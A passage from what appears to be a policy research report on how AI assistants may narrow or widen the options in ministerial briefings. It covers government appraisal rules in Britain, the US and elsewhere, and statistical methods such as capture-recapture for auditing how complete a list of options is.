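| Ask for a much longer list | Large gain | Small, steady gain | Better odds that one is excellent |
| Ask for several answers with probabilities | No gain in itself | Gain, mostly in creative writing | About the same |
| Give the model different roles | No gain in itself | Large gain | No data |
| Combine several developers' models | Possible gain | Anything from almost no gain to human level | Little evidence |
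| Write your own list first | Possible gain | No clear gain, but less overlap with the LLM | Depends on the time available |
| Have the LLM ask questions | No data | Gain over a single rewrite | Gain |

None of these experiments used a ministerial briefing, so the table is a guide to what governments should try first.

### Advocates and dissenters

Governments had ways to widen a list of options long before LLMs. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents should hear the case for each competing option from someone who supports it. A neutral "custodian" would keep the debate fair, for example by finding an advocate for an option that had none. George thought the system needed time for debate, a president who took part, and advocates with roughly equal information, staff, status and skill.

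An assistant can partly make up for a lack of staff. A two-person team that favours special administration could use one to prepare a case as detailed as the finance unit's case for a loan. But the assistant can't give the team the finance unit's status or make the minister listen.

A simpler remedy is to assign a devil's advocate. In a 1990 review of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that this led to better decisions than relying on an expert's advice alone. But listeners can easily dismiss an assigned critic, as Ball found when the White House treated his sincere objections as a routine exercise.

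The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two kinds of dissent in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups found more good solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This was true even when the group knew the role-player really held the assigned view. In related work, Nemeth found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already had.

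A model that an official has told to dissent is much closer to an assigned dissenter. The official knows why it disagrees and can make it argue the opposite with the next prompt. The model has nothing to lose by objecting, and a sycophantic one may drop its objection as soon as the official pushes back. Nemeth studied people, though, and readers may react differently to a machine. A model that suggests special administration without being asked to disagree is also harder to dismiss as playing a role.

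An assistant's arguments may still be useful even if its dissent is not very persuasive. The most promising arrangement is probably for an official who sincerely supports the neglected option to have the assistant research the case for it. The assistant can do the research with little effort, and the official will keep raising the option after the first meeting.

### The costs of a longer list

A minister with three minutes to make a decision can spend a minute on each of three options, but only nine seconds on each of twenty. Somebody still has to shorten the longer list, and may cut the unusual options that the assistant added.

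Assistants also make it easier to pad a list of options. A drafter who wants the loan to look moderate can ask for a more expensive rescue and a hopelessly weak one, and receive two well-written paragraphs on each. Officials could always do this, but it took more work, and clumsy writing might have revealed the padding.

When ministers find their own options, they may become attached to superficial talking points, which the Institute for Government thought could make it harder for officials to give good advice and for the private office to decide what most needs the minister's attention. A minister who reads three persuasive paragraphs about breaking up the water company might have officials spend a fortnight on an idea that a specialist could have rejected in an hour. But the same conversation with the assistant might also turn up a useful option, such as special administration, so having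 a specialist check the minister's ideas quickly makes more sense than discouraging the questions.

### Widening the water company's list

An assistant is most likely to widen the list when officials ask an open question, have relevant files and know enough to judge the answers. Suppose the water company has a month's cash left. The policy team first spends an hour writing down its own options. It then asks models from two developers how to keep the water running, rather than how to keep the company solvent. It asks for ten responses from the viewpoints of a lender, an insolvency lawyer and a customer. The files include insolvency law and records of earlier rescues as well as price reviews.

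The team keeps every distinct suggestion until someone who has worked on company rescues has reviewed it. That person merges the five versions of a loan into one and rejects anything illegal. A colleague who thinks special administration is the best answer writes the case for it with the assistant's help. The minister receives four or five options that differ in kind, along with a line describing each of the others and why the team rejected it.

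If the money runs out tomorrow, the team won't have time to do all this. It should probably use the assistant from the start, but it can still change the prompt. "Give me three ways to keep this company solvent" will most likely produce the loan, higher bills and tighter supervision. Asking for ten ways to keep the water running, including some the model would rarely suggest, takes no longer to type and makes special administration much more likely to appear.

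## What do current rules require on options and on AI use?

In Britain and the United States, rules that long predate AI assistants usually require officials to compare several options before they spend a lot of money, regulate an industry or approve a project that could harm the environment. These rules don't apply to most of the briefings that ministers read. Newer guidance covers how officials use AI, but it is mainly about accuracy, bias and security.

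### Britain's long list

The most detailed British rules are in *The Green Book* (2026), which the Treasury maintains. Departments must follow it for proposals that involve significant public spending, and should use it for regulations. Officials set an objective, draw up a long list of ways to achieve it, cut that to a short list of about five, and analyse the costs and benefits. They must record which options they considered and why they dropped any of them. If the water company's policy team had done this, the minister could have looked up what happened to special administration.

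Business as usual, meaning what would happen if current arrangements continued, always stays on the short list. Officials must describe it fairly, because exaggerating its costs makes intervention look better. A drafter would break that rule by implying that the water company would get nothing without a new loan, when it was due £40 million anyway.

A short list can follow the guidance and still offer little choice. The typical five options are business as usual, the minimum that meets the objective, a preferred option, and more and less ambitious versions of the preferred option. A department could fill that list with business as usual and four loans that differ only in size, much like the variations on 40,000 troops that annoyed Obama. Officials are allowed, but not required, to add options that differ in kind.

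The recommended way to build the list is a workshop in which officials and outside experts split the problem into five parts: scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding. They suggest choices for each part, reject those that fail basic tests such as affordability, and combine the rest. In the Green Book's worked example, a programme to link five cities, the choices could make 576 combinations, excluding business as usual, and the workshop's rejections reduce these to 36.

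All 576 are roads because the example starts from a road-building programme, so someone had already ruled out railways and buses at a higher level. Officials working on a project don't have to justify the programme above it. This is sensible, because otherwise they would have to reargue the case for a railway every time it needed new signals. But the most important narrowing can therefore happen before officials start the long list.

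The objective matters just as much, because officials must drop any option that doesn't meet it, except business as usual. If the objective is to keep the water company solvent, they would have to reject special administration, and would have a valid reason for doing so. The Green Book does recommend objectives based on outcomes, such as a reliable water supply, because there is often more than one way to achieve an outcome.

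The Treasury can enforce these rules on the largest proposals because it has to approve the money. Yet the Green Book acknowledges that officials often overlook the long list and are tempted to go straight to detailed analysis. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) lists six problems that prompted the latest changes, and none is about missing options. One of the changes should still help, because the government now consistently publishes business cases for major projects and outsiders can check what officials considered. The Treasury has not yet published its promised guidance on how much detail is proportionate for smaller proposals.

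### American rules after 2025

A 1993 executive order requires American agencies to analyse alternatives to their most significant regulations. The White House budget office (OMB) explains how in guidance called Circular A-4, which it revised in 2023 (OMB, 2023). The threshold is an economic effect of $100 million a year, according to the website PolicyRisk. An office within OMB reviews the analysis and can send it back.

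The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 applied to proposed regulations from March 2024, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. The 2003 version is back in force, as *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) explains. It generally asks for at least three options: the agency's preferred rule, a stricter one and a looser one. Robinson notes in *Guidance is not enough* that OMB had not rescinded A-94, its similar circular on federal spending, when she wrote.

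The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes an October 2025 memo from a senior OMB official that exempts repeals of "facially unlawful" regulations from the analysis and sets a presumptive review period of 14 days. An agency could therefore repeal such a regulation without comparing repeal with amendment.

Compliance was patchy even when the requirements were stable. In a 2000 study of 48 major health, safety and environmental regulations, the economist Robert Hahn and colleagues found that agencies had discussed no alternatives for 27 per cent and had quantified the costs and benefits of alternatives for only 31 per cent. The study is old, but the agencies knew that the White House would read their work, which is more scrutiny than most briefings get.

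Environmental law is firmer. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), an agency planning a major action that would significantly affect the environment must consider a "reasonable range of alternatives", including taking no action. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) summarises this duty while abolishing the detailed rules that explained it. The alternatives must be feasible and meet the proposal's "purpose and need", which the agency usually writes. For example, repairing leaky pipes is an alternative if the purpose is to secure the water supply, but not if it is to build a reservoir.

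The council, a White House office, finalized the removal in January 2026 (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026). The following month, the Interior Department rescinded more than 80 per cent of its NEPA regulations and moved its policies into a handbook, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*.

NEPA still requires agencies to consider alternatives, and people can sue an agency that doesn't, which is a more direct route to court than the Green Book or Circular A-4 gives them. But in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on how detailed NEPA reviews should be. NEPA has never required an agency to choose the least harmful option, but *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, notes many cases in which the process, including information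 about alternatives, affected the decision.

### Why most briefings fall outside these rules

Ministers make many decisions that involve no large sum, new regulation or construction project, such as how to respond to a strike or what to say to a foreign government. Many of the biggest government decisions are also of this kind. None of these rules would have required Johnson's advisers to include withdrawal from Vietnam or Obama's generals to offer a smaller troop increase.

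Even when the rules do apply, they may apply too late. A large loan to the water company would probably need a business case that follows the Green Book. But the minister may choose the loan from a two-page submission, and officials may then start the business case with the objective of lending the money well. The other options for the water company would be ruled out before anyone had to write a long list.

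### Official guidance on AI

The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) has ten principles, including "meaningful human control at the right stages". People must validate high-risk decisions that AI influences, and central departments must publish a record of the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. These records describe a tool, such as Redbox, but not the individual questions officials ask it.

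In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a website, the AI Knowledge Hub, had superseded the Playbook (Parallel Parliament). The UK government kept the ten principles there in a shorter form. They still require people to validate high-risk decisions, but it is unclear whether that rule covers a submission, because a list of options is not itself a decision. Officials can also choose to share their prompts through a form.

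In September 2026 the Hub briefly carried advice that could have narrowed lists of options. The Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* told civil servants to keep prompts short, use as few as possible and choose the smallest model that would do the job, mainly to save energy. This could discourage them from asking again, asking for more options or asking a second model, and most ways of getting unusual options from an assistant involve one of these.

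The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, ordered a change to the AI guidance for civil servants because it did not reflect the government's ambition to use more AI. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the new version puts more emphasis on responsible use. Officials are responsible for any content or decisions they produce with AI. They must also check its output for inaccuracies, bias and unfairness, but these checks would not reveal a missing option.

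German guidance is better on prompts. BMDS's *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, the federal guidelines on AI, include separate rules for users. AlgorithmWatch reports that the guidelines encourage officials to try several prompts for a task. *Using Large Language Models responsibly in the civil service* (2025), a guide for British officials from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, gives the same advice. The German guidelines also call for traceable results and human oversight, but they let each authority decide which steps can use AI while keeping the results traceable.

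The guidelines also recommend transparency. However, a paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites 2026 press reports that editors had not known about the use of AI in guest articles by Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* removed one article from its website, and *Handelsblatt* took another down while it checked for AI use. Newspapers could investigate because the articles were public, which most briefings are not.

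Germany's government says existing law covers AI in the administration, mainly through the EU's AI Act and rules on administrative procedure and data protection (Bundestag (2026)). The Act requires logging and human oversight, but mainly for high-risk systems. These include tools that help decide who can receive public benefits, but probably not an assistant that drafts a briefing.

New Zealand has given the clearest answer about briefings themselves. Asked whether papers for senior leaders had a check box to disclose AI use, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet replied that its templates for formal briefings did not (*Official Information Act request relating to Paerata and the use of AI*, 2025). It pointed instead to a principle in its AI policy that people should review and validate what the AI produces.

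Readers would have learned very little from a tick-box for AI use, because an official would tick it whether an AI assistant had fixed the grammar or supplied all three options.

### Human oversight without instructions

AlgorithmWatch's main criticism of official guidance is that it treats human oversight as "a principle to affirm rather than a practice to specify". Guidance tells officials to review AI output, but not how to find a slant that fact-checking would miss. The British Playbook assumes that a reviewer can tell what the AI contributed, which is difficult once an official has edited the draft. Someone who skims a draft and approves it has technically kept a human in the loop. Reviewers who check one draft at a time also can't tell if five departments have received the same three options.

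AlgorithmWatch is working on three principles of its own. First, officials should treat every AI output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make. Second, they must show how they challenged or accepted those choices. Third, the organisation should have staff record and discuss their experiences with AI together. The second principle is the most useful for option lists, because an official could comply by noting which of the assistant's suggestions the team dropped and which options the team added. AlgorithmWatch calls the principles tentative and has not yet worked out how to apply them.

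Fourie and colleagues propose five principles, whose initials spell CRAFT. They are easier to assess when applied to the water company.

| Principle | What it asks | How the policy team could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Choose what the LLM is for, and stay able to work without it | Keep someone who can draw up a list unaided |
| Rigour | Verify its output against original sources | Check the loan figures and the insolvency law |
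| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision it contributed to | Put an official's name to the list of options |
| Fairness | Find out which groups, ideas and perspectives it has under-represented, and look elsewhere for them | Ask an insolvency lawyer what is missing |
| Transparency | Disclose more as its role moves from wording to substance | Say which options the assistant suggested |

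The fairness principle would help most in restoring special administration as an option. Fourie and colleagues are mainly concerned about people and countries that are scarce in training data, but their wording covers ideas too. The principle also directs officials to sources beyond the model, which an instruction to "check the output" does not. The transparency principle solves the problem with New Zealand's hypothetical box, because an official who only corrected the grammar would have little to disclose.

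Fourie and colleagues disclosed that an LLM had helped to collect and synthesise sources, critique the document and draft its summary table. AlgorithmWatch disclosed that one of its two authors used AI for research, argument and writing, while the other used it only at the end, to check for issues and omissions. An official could write a similar note in a few minutes, but a minister reading it would not know which ideas came from the AI.

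### Would records make officials less candid?

Any safeguard adds work to a job that is already slow and bureaucratic. AlgorithmWatch accepts this objection but argues that some friction is an essential part of democracy. How much work a safeguard adds also depends on what officials have to record. One special adviser reported receiving at most 50 submissions a day. If a note on the origin of the options took ten minutes per submission, that would add about eight hours of work a day across the department. Software can save the prompts automatically, but the records are useful only if somebody reads them.

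The risk to candour is more serious. "What happens if we let the company fail?" is a good question to ask an assistant, but an official may not type it if they expect it to appear in a newspaper and embarrass the minister. Logging would then narrow the list of options it was meant to protect. Some officials would probably switch to ChatGPT on their own phones, where the department keeps no record.

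British freedom-of-information law offers some protection, because departments can withhold material about policy they are still forming if the public interest favours secrecy. But officials can't be sure how a tribunal will weigh that interest years later. A reasonable compromise would be to put a short note on the options in the submission and keep the full prompts in the department's files, with limits on who can read them. The minister mostly needs to know which options the team rejected and why, and seldom needs to see the prompts themselves.

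### Asking for prompts afterwards

The release of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history in 2025 suggested that the public could obtain ministers' prompts. When someone then asked for those of four other ministers in the same department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it. It called the request "vexatious", which here meant too burdensome to answer. In its *Response* (2025), the department also refused a request for ministers' chatbot records from across the government.

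The burden is probably real, since someone has to read every exchange and remove anything sensitive. But a narrower request, such as one for the prompts behind the water company's options, would be much easier to answer if the department kept each submission's prompts together.

Departments may also refuse to say whether they hold the information requested. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, asked the British tax authority, HMRC, about its use of LLMs in checking claims. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) recounts that HMRC first confirmed it had relevant information but withheld it, saying disclosure could harm tax collection. HMRC later refused to confirm or deny that it had any. More than a year and a half after the request, the tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information.

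These requests work only if the records exist, and departments say they kept none of the prompts for Redbox. British public records law leaves departments to decide which records to preserve, and they may not consider a discarded draft worth keeping. AlgorithmWatch suggests learning from how governments have handled WhatsApp, which officials also began using before anyone had decided which records to keep.

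US federal rules treat a working draft as a record if its author circulated it to colleagues for official purposes and it contains unique information that helps explain a decision. The drafts of November 1964 would easily meet that test. A conversation with an AI assistant may not, because the official might never show it to anyone. An official who asks for options, reads eight and copies three into a memo may not have to keep the other five.

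## How could the completeness of a list be measured?

Nobody has a full list of what a government could do about a failing water company, so an auditor can't count the options a briefing leaves out. The auditor has to compare the briefing with something else, such as other people's lists, a set of categories, another run of the same AI assistant, or the ideas that came up after the decision.

A longer list isn't necessarily more complete, because some of the extra options may be worthless. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on how LLMs represent human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that a model can produce many different answers without covering the views people actually hold. They also argue that any claim to represent people's views must say whose views count. A customers' group may see obvious gaps in a list that satisfies the water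 regulator.

### Comparing the list with other people's

The most direct measure is recall, the share of options on a reference list that also appear in the briefing. An auditor could build the reference list by asking outside experts for options and adding proposals from consultation responses and opposition parties. For American regulations, the auditor could also use the public comments in DOCKET. A panel would then merge duplicates and rate each option's merit without knowing who suggested it.

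Suppose the panel gives 3 points each to the loan, special administration and the debt write-down, 2 each to higher bills and public ownership, and 1 each to tighter supervision, the break-up and waiting, for a total of 16. A briefing with the loan, higher bills and tighter supervision scores 6, or 38 per cent. One with the loan, special administration and the write-down scores 9, or 56 per cent, though both contain three of the eight options. No three-option briefing can score more than 9, so it is fairer to judge a short list against the maximum for its length. On that measure, the two briefings score 67 and 100 per cent.

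Researchers who review scientific evidence already use a simple form of this test. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, the review team listed 30 important articles, and its searches found 29 of them. But the team had adjusted its search terms to find those articles, so the high result is partly due to that adjustment. Officials could similarly fit their drafts to the reference list if they knew what was on it, so the auditor should withhold the list until they have finished drafting.

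In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert tried something similar with policy objectives, the aims a decision should serve, rather than options. They asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives on six subjects, such as evacuating large buildings, for which decision analysts had published careful lists. They rated the model's lists from 1 to 7 on nine qualities and asked at least one of the analysts who wrote each published list to review the ratings. The median score for completeness was 2.75. A more detailed prompt, which explained what a complete list should contain, made little difference.

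GPT-4o Mini is now far out of date, and the study did not compare it with ordinary officials. Keeney, who wrote one of the expert lists, thought the model's two lists on the same subject were "better than most individuals could create". The model did best on energy decisions in a defence department, perhaps because the experts had taken their objectives from public documents that the model could have learned from. An unpublished reference list would avoid that problem.

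Experts also forget relevant options. In *Generating Objectives*, people left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant to their own decisions, and they thought the missing ones were almost as important as those they had listed. The auditor should therefore show each expert the pooled list and ask which options they would add. Ministers could answer the same question after a decision.

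If the experts all miss an option, a briefing that also misses it can still score 100 per cent. A good average can also hide a bad result for one group. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example in which a model matches a population's overall opinion exactly but gets the views of both groups within it backwards. For the water company, an auditor could report recall separately for options proposed by lenders, customers and unions.

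### Checking the types of option and who they affect

An auditor can also check a list against the main types of government action, without asking anyone for more options.

| Type of action | Example for the water company |
|---|---|
| Rules and legal powers | Tighter supervision, special administration, a break-up |
| Taxes and charges | Higher bills |
| Spending | An emergency loan |
| Information | Making the company publish its cash position every week |
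| Direct provision | Public ownership |
| Inaction | Waiting |

A briefing that offers the loan, higher bills and tighter supervision covers three of the six types. But tighter supervision is in the same row as special administration, so this check would not reveal that special administration is missing. The debt write-down doesn't fit neatly into any row, because the government would be pressuring lenders. A finer set of categories might include insolvency procedures, but only if its author had thought of them.

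Checking who bears the cost of each option works better here. Taxpayers take the risk of the loan, customers pay the higher bills, and tighter supervision costs nobody very much. None of the three options makes the lenders take a loss. An auditor who noticed this would ask about the write-down, and probably about special administration.

New Zealand already has a checklist of this kind. The Policy Project's *Policy Quality Framework* (2025), from a team in the prime minister's department, asks for regulatory and non-regulatory options, including doing nothing, and for possible partnerships with Māori, businesses and non-governmental organisations. It also asks officials to identify who each option would affect and to explain why they left out other options.

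Categories can help people write the list as well as check it. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* found that people thought of more objectives, with no loss of quality, when researchers gave them category names, or when researchers told them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Giving people sample objectives helped less.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

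Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software and the number of academic articles on a topic. If two lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ items and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

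*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a human team lists the eight responses to the water company's trouble. An assistant lists six, of which four are also on the team's list and two are new, a merger with a neighbouring company and a sale of new shares. The assistant found half of the team's options. If it also found half of all the options, the estimated total is 12, calculated as 8 × 6 / 4. The two lists contain ten different options, so about two are missing from both. Chapman's formula, a version for small samples, gives a total of 11.6. The epidemiological paper *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* used this formula.

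| Lists compared | Options in common | Different options found | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team (8) and assistant (6) | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| The same lists, with one match rejected | 3 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Two runs of one model (6 each) | 5 | 7 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

The second row shows how much one judgement can change the count. If the auditor decides that the assistant's "government-backed credit line" is not the same option as the team's emergency loan, the number of missing options rises from two to five. Turobov and Coyle recommend treating the written rules for sorting policy documents into themes as a governance document. The auditor should treat the rules for matching options the same way and write them before seeing any lists.

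The two model runs in the third row appear to have found almost everything, although at least ten options exist. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but a model that lists a loan in one run will probably list it again in the next. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one dataset, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models had more correlated errors, so better models may not make the lists any more independent. Neither study tested lists of policy options.

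Two lists made by people can have the same problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) estimated the number of people in England with a serious heroin or crack cocaine problem from lists of those in treatment, arrested for possession or on probation. The lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Estimating the total is difficult partly because services refer people to each other. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them in the second.

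An official who reads the assistant's answer before writing their own list is doing much the same thing. The two lists then overlap heavily, and the formula gives a low estimate of how many options are missing. The auditor can't detect this from the lists alone and needs to know who saw the other list before writing their own. Even independent lists tend to share the obvious options, which makes the estimated total too low. Twelve is therefore best treated as a rough minimum.

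### Using many lists

With several lists, an auditor can use the Chao1 estimator, which ecologists developed to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If *c* is the number of different options found, *f*₁ the number that appear once and *f*₂ the number that appear twice, then

*N* = *c* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose five drafters each list six options for the water company. Together they produce 12 different options, of which four appear on only one list and two appear on exactly two. The estimated total is 12 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 16, so at least four options are probably missing. Many options that appear only once suggest that there are more to find. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, uses a closely related estimator called Chao2, which suits lists where each item is either present or absent. Chao2 gives a total of about 15 in this example.

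Trushkowsky, Kraska and colleagues (2012), in *Getting It All from the Crowd*, tested this kind of estimate by paying online workers a cent for each item they named. The estimates for American states were close to 50 well before the workers had named all the states. The estimates for members of the United Nations were good on average but sometimes too high, because a few people supplied many of the answers. One person rarely repeats an answer, so a long run of answers from the same person can make it seem that many items are still unnamed. The estimates for ice cream flavours never settled.

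Policy options have no official list and people can always invent another, so they are more like ice cream flavours than states. Trushkowsky and colleagues quote the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1953 that it is usually possible to estimate only a lower bound on the number of species. For sets like this, they suggest estimating how many new items further effort would add. In the water example, four of the 30 suggestions appeared only once, so the chance that the next suggestion will be new is about 4 in 30, or 13 per cent. At that rate, a team might keep going if it had a week left, but would probably stop if it had only an hour.

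Useless options can badly distort the estimate. If two of the drafters each add one useless option, the water company's estimate rises from 16 to 14 + 36/4 = 23. Biologists have a similar problem when errors in reading DNA add nonexistent species to their counts. *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* found that these false species severely inflated Chao1 estimates. The auditor should therefore remove useless options before counting.

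Researchers have also applied these methods to LLMs. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to the same question could have, including those not yet seen. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) estimates how many unique ideas a model can produce with a given prompting technique, and warns that this is not the total number of ideas that exist. So if 50 runs suggest that a model has almost no new options to offer on the water company, the team should ask someone else for more.

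### Changing the request

An auditor can test how much a list depends on the request by changing one detail at a time, such as the minister's name, the governing party or the definition of the problem. The files, the model version and everything else must stay the same. The auditor then runs each request many times and records which options appear.

Suppose special administration appears in 12 of 20 drafts when the request is to keep the water running, but in only one of 20 when it is to keep the company solvent. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, but it could easily produce a gap between eight and five.

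The auditor also needs to know how much the answers vary when the request stays the same. Yao measured this by randomly dividing a model's answers to the same request into two halves. About 30 per cent of the kinds of opinion found in one half had no close match in the other. If 35 per cent of the options differ when the minister's party is changed, the party may account for only about 5 percentage points of that. An LLM can do much of the sorting, since people who checked 398 of the opinions that Yao's software extracted judged 98 per cent of them correct.

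Some differences are justified. A minister who has promised not to nationalise anything might reasonably get less detail on public ownership. But the list should still mention special administration whichever party is in power, and AlgorithmWatch's reversal on AI regulation shows why this is worth checking. The method can't detect an option that is missing from every version, so a list that stays the same across versions may still be incomplete.

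### Looking back at closed decisions

Some missing options become visible later. Two years after the water decision, an auditor could look for alternatives in parliamentary inquiries, court cases, newspapers and the government's own later policies. The auditor would ask whether each option was feasible at the time and whether officials could reasonably have known about it. The files may show whether the team considered an option and dropped it or never thought of it.

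This is roughly what the Pentagon's historians did for Vietnam, and it can reveal options that no panel of experts would have suggested in advance. But failures attract more attention than successes. If the loan goes badly, dozens of people will say special administration was the obvious answer, but if it goes well, people may not notice that the option was missing from the list. The auditor should therefore choose decisions at random rather than pick famous disasters.

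A current LLM is also a poor judge of what people could have known at the time, because it may have learned the outcome in training. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* had a similar problem, since the answers to its forecasting questions may have been in the models' training data. It repeated its main analysis on 414 questions that passed a check for such leaks. Reviews also take so long that the department will probably have replaced the assistant before the results arrive.

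### What governments already check

The closest existing practice is in New Zealand, where every agency with a policy budget must assess a random sample of its policy papers each year and publish the average score. The Policy Project's *A guide for panels assessing policy advice papers* (2025) suggests panels of three to five people and at least 50 papers for a large agency. Panel members who helped write a paper should not score it. Some agencies use outside assessors such as the research institute NZIER, which can report results directly to the Auditor General, according to NZIER's *Quality of policy advice*.

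These panels judge whether a paper covers a range of options and explains what it excludes. They don't have to write their own lists first, so they can easily miss an option that the drafter never thought of. Scoring can also vary between agencies. DPMC's *Policy Quality Framework* (2023) reports that an independent panel reassessed two papers from each agency and found some differences in sampling and scoring, especially for high-scoring papers.

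Governments have also compared AI with people on related tasks. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) describes a British test in which an AI-assisted evidence review took 90.5 hours and a human-only one took 117.75. The officials assessed speed and quality, but their prompt asked for only three or four main policy implications, so we can learn little from the test about how many the AI could have found. In Australia, reviewers who didn't know AI was involved scored summaries on qualities such as coherence and references. They gave human summaries 81 per cent and an early model's 47 per cent, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Safaei and Longo asked experts to judge whether AI-written briefing notes were useful, which is closer to a minister's needs.

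Software companies and researchers sometimes use "audit" to mean something else. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *Policy-as-Skill*, propose a system that records the evidence and policy version behind each AI answer and sends difficult cases to a person. The system got a perfect score for "audit completeness" because its records had all the required fields, although only 54 per cent of its decisions matched the reference answers. A record of the water briefing could also have every required field without mentioning special administration.

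### An audit that a department could run

A department could combine New Zealand's sampling with methods from other fields. It would first draw a random sample of, say, 40 requests for advice, spread across policy areas and levels of urgency. Two small teams would then receive each request with the same files and the same amount of time, and a coin toss would decide which team could use an AI assistant. Simply comparing existing AI-assisted briefings with the rest would be misleading, because officials may use AI mostly for easy subjects or tight deadlines.

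The teams would write only a list of options, to save time. If each team had two people and took half a day per request, the 40 requests would need 80 person-days, plus time for the outside experts. Someone else would put both lists, and the options from the real submission, into the same plain format, so that the panel couldn't recognise an LLM's style. The experts would write their own lists before seeing any of these. The panel would then rate every option blind.

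For the real submission, the policy team would also keep a log of dropped options, with one line for each recording who or what suggested it, and when and why the team dropped it. Using the earlier points for the water company, the full reference list is worth 16 points. The policy team thought of six options worth 12 points, and the submission contained three worth 6. Drafting lost 4 points and clearance lost 6, so a better assistant could have recovered less than half of the 10 missing points.

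Forty requests would be enough to detect only large differences. Suppose teams without an assistant list the best-rated option 60 per cent of the time and teams with one list it 75 per cent of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 150 lists from each group, so departments would probably have to pool their results or repeat the audit for several years.

Secret papers are harder to include, but leaving them out would exclude decisions like those on Vietnam. The New Zealand guide says panel members need the right security clearance for classified papers. A government could use cleared staff from other departments, retired officials and its national auditor, then publish only totals. Relying on people with clearance would weaken the reference list, because they often have similar careers. For some subjects, the auditor could give uncleared experts a fictional version of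 the problem and ask them for options.

The panel should also know about any limits the minister set. If the minister had already ruled out public ownership, the drafters shouldn't lose points for omitting it, but the audit should still record that the minister excluded it.

### Padding the list

Once officials know that an auditor measures recall, they can raise their scores by listing more options. When Spangher and colleagues had models comment on regulations from the viewpoints of seven kinds of stakeholder, recall (the share of people's claims that the models reproduced) rose by 12 to 27 percentage points. It rose mostly because the models wrote more claims, three to six times as many in all but one case. The share of the models' claims that people had also made rose by at most 2.2 points.

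Long lists can be incomplete as well as padded. Almost every list in Simon and Siebert's study had 20 objectives, and the median score for concision was 2 out of 7, even lower than the score for completeness.

An auditor can reduce the reward for padding by giving worthless options no points, setting the same maximum length for every list and merging minor variations, so that four loans of different sizes count as one option. The auditor should also report the share of options on each list that the panel thought worth considering. This would penalise some unusual ideas that the panel wrongly dismissed, so at least one panel member should be able to protect an option that the others rate badly.

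New Zealand's agencies set a target for their average policy score. A similar target for completeness would tempt departments to choose easy requests or friendly experts, so an outside body should draw the sample of requests and choose the experts. It should also keep the results out of individual officials' performance reviews, because an official who expects a bad mark for every dropped option has a reason to leave some options out of the log.
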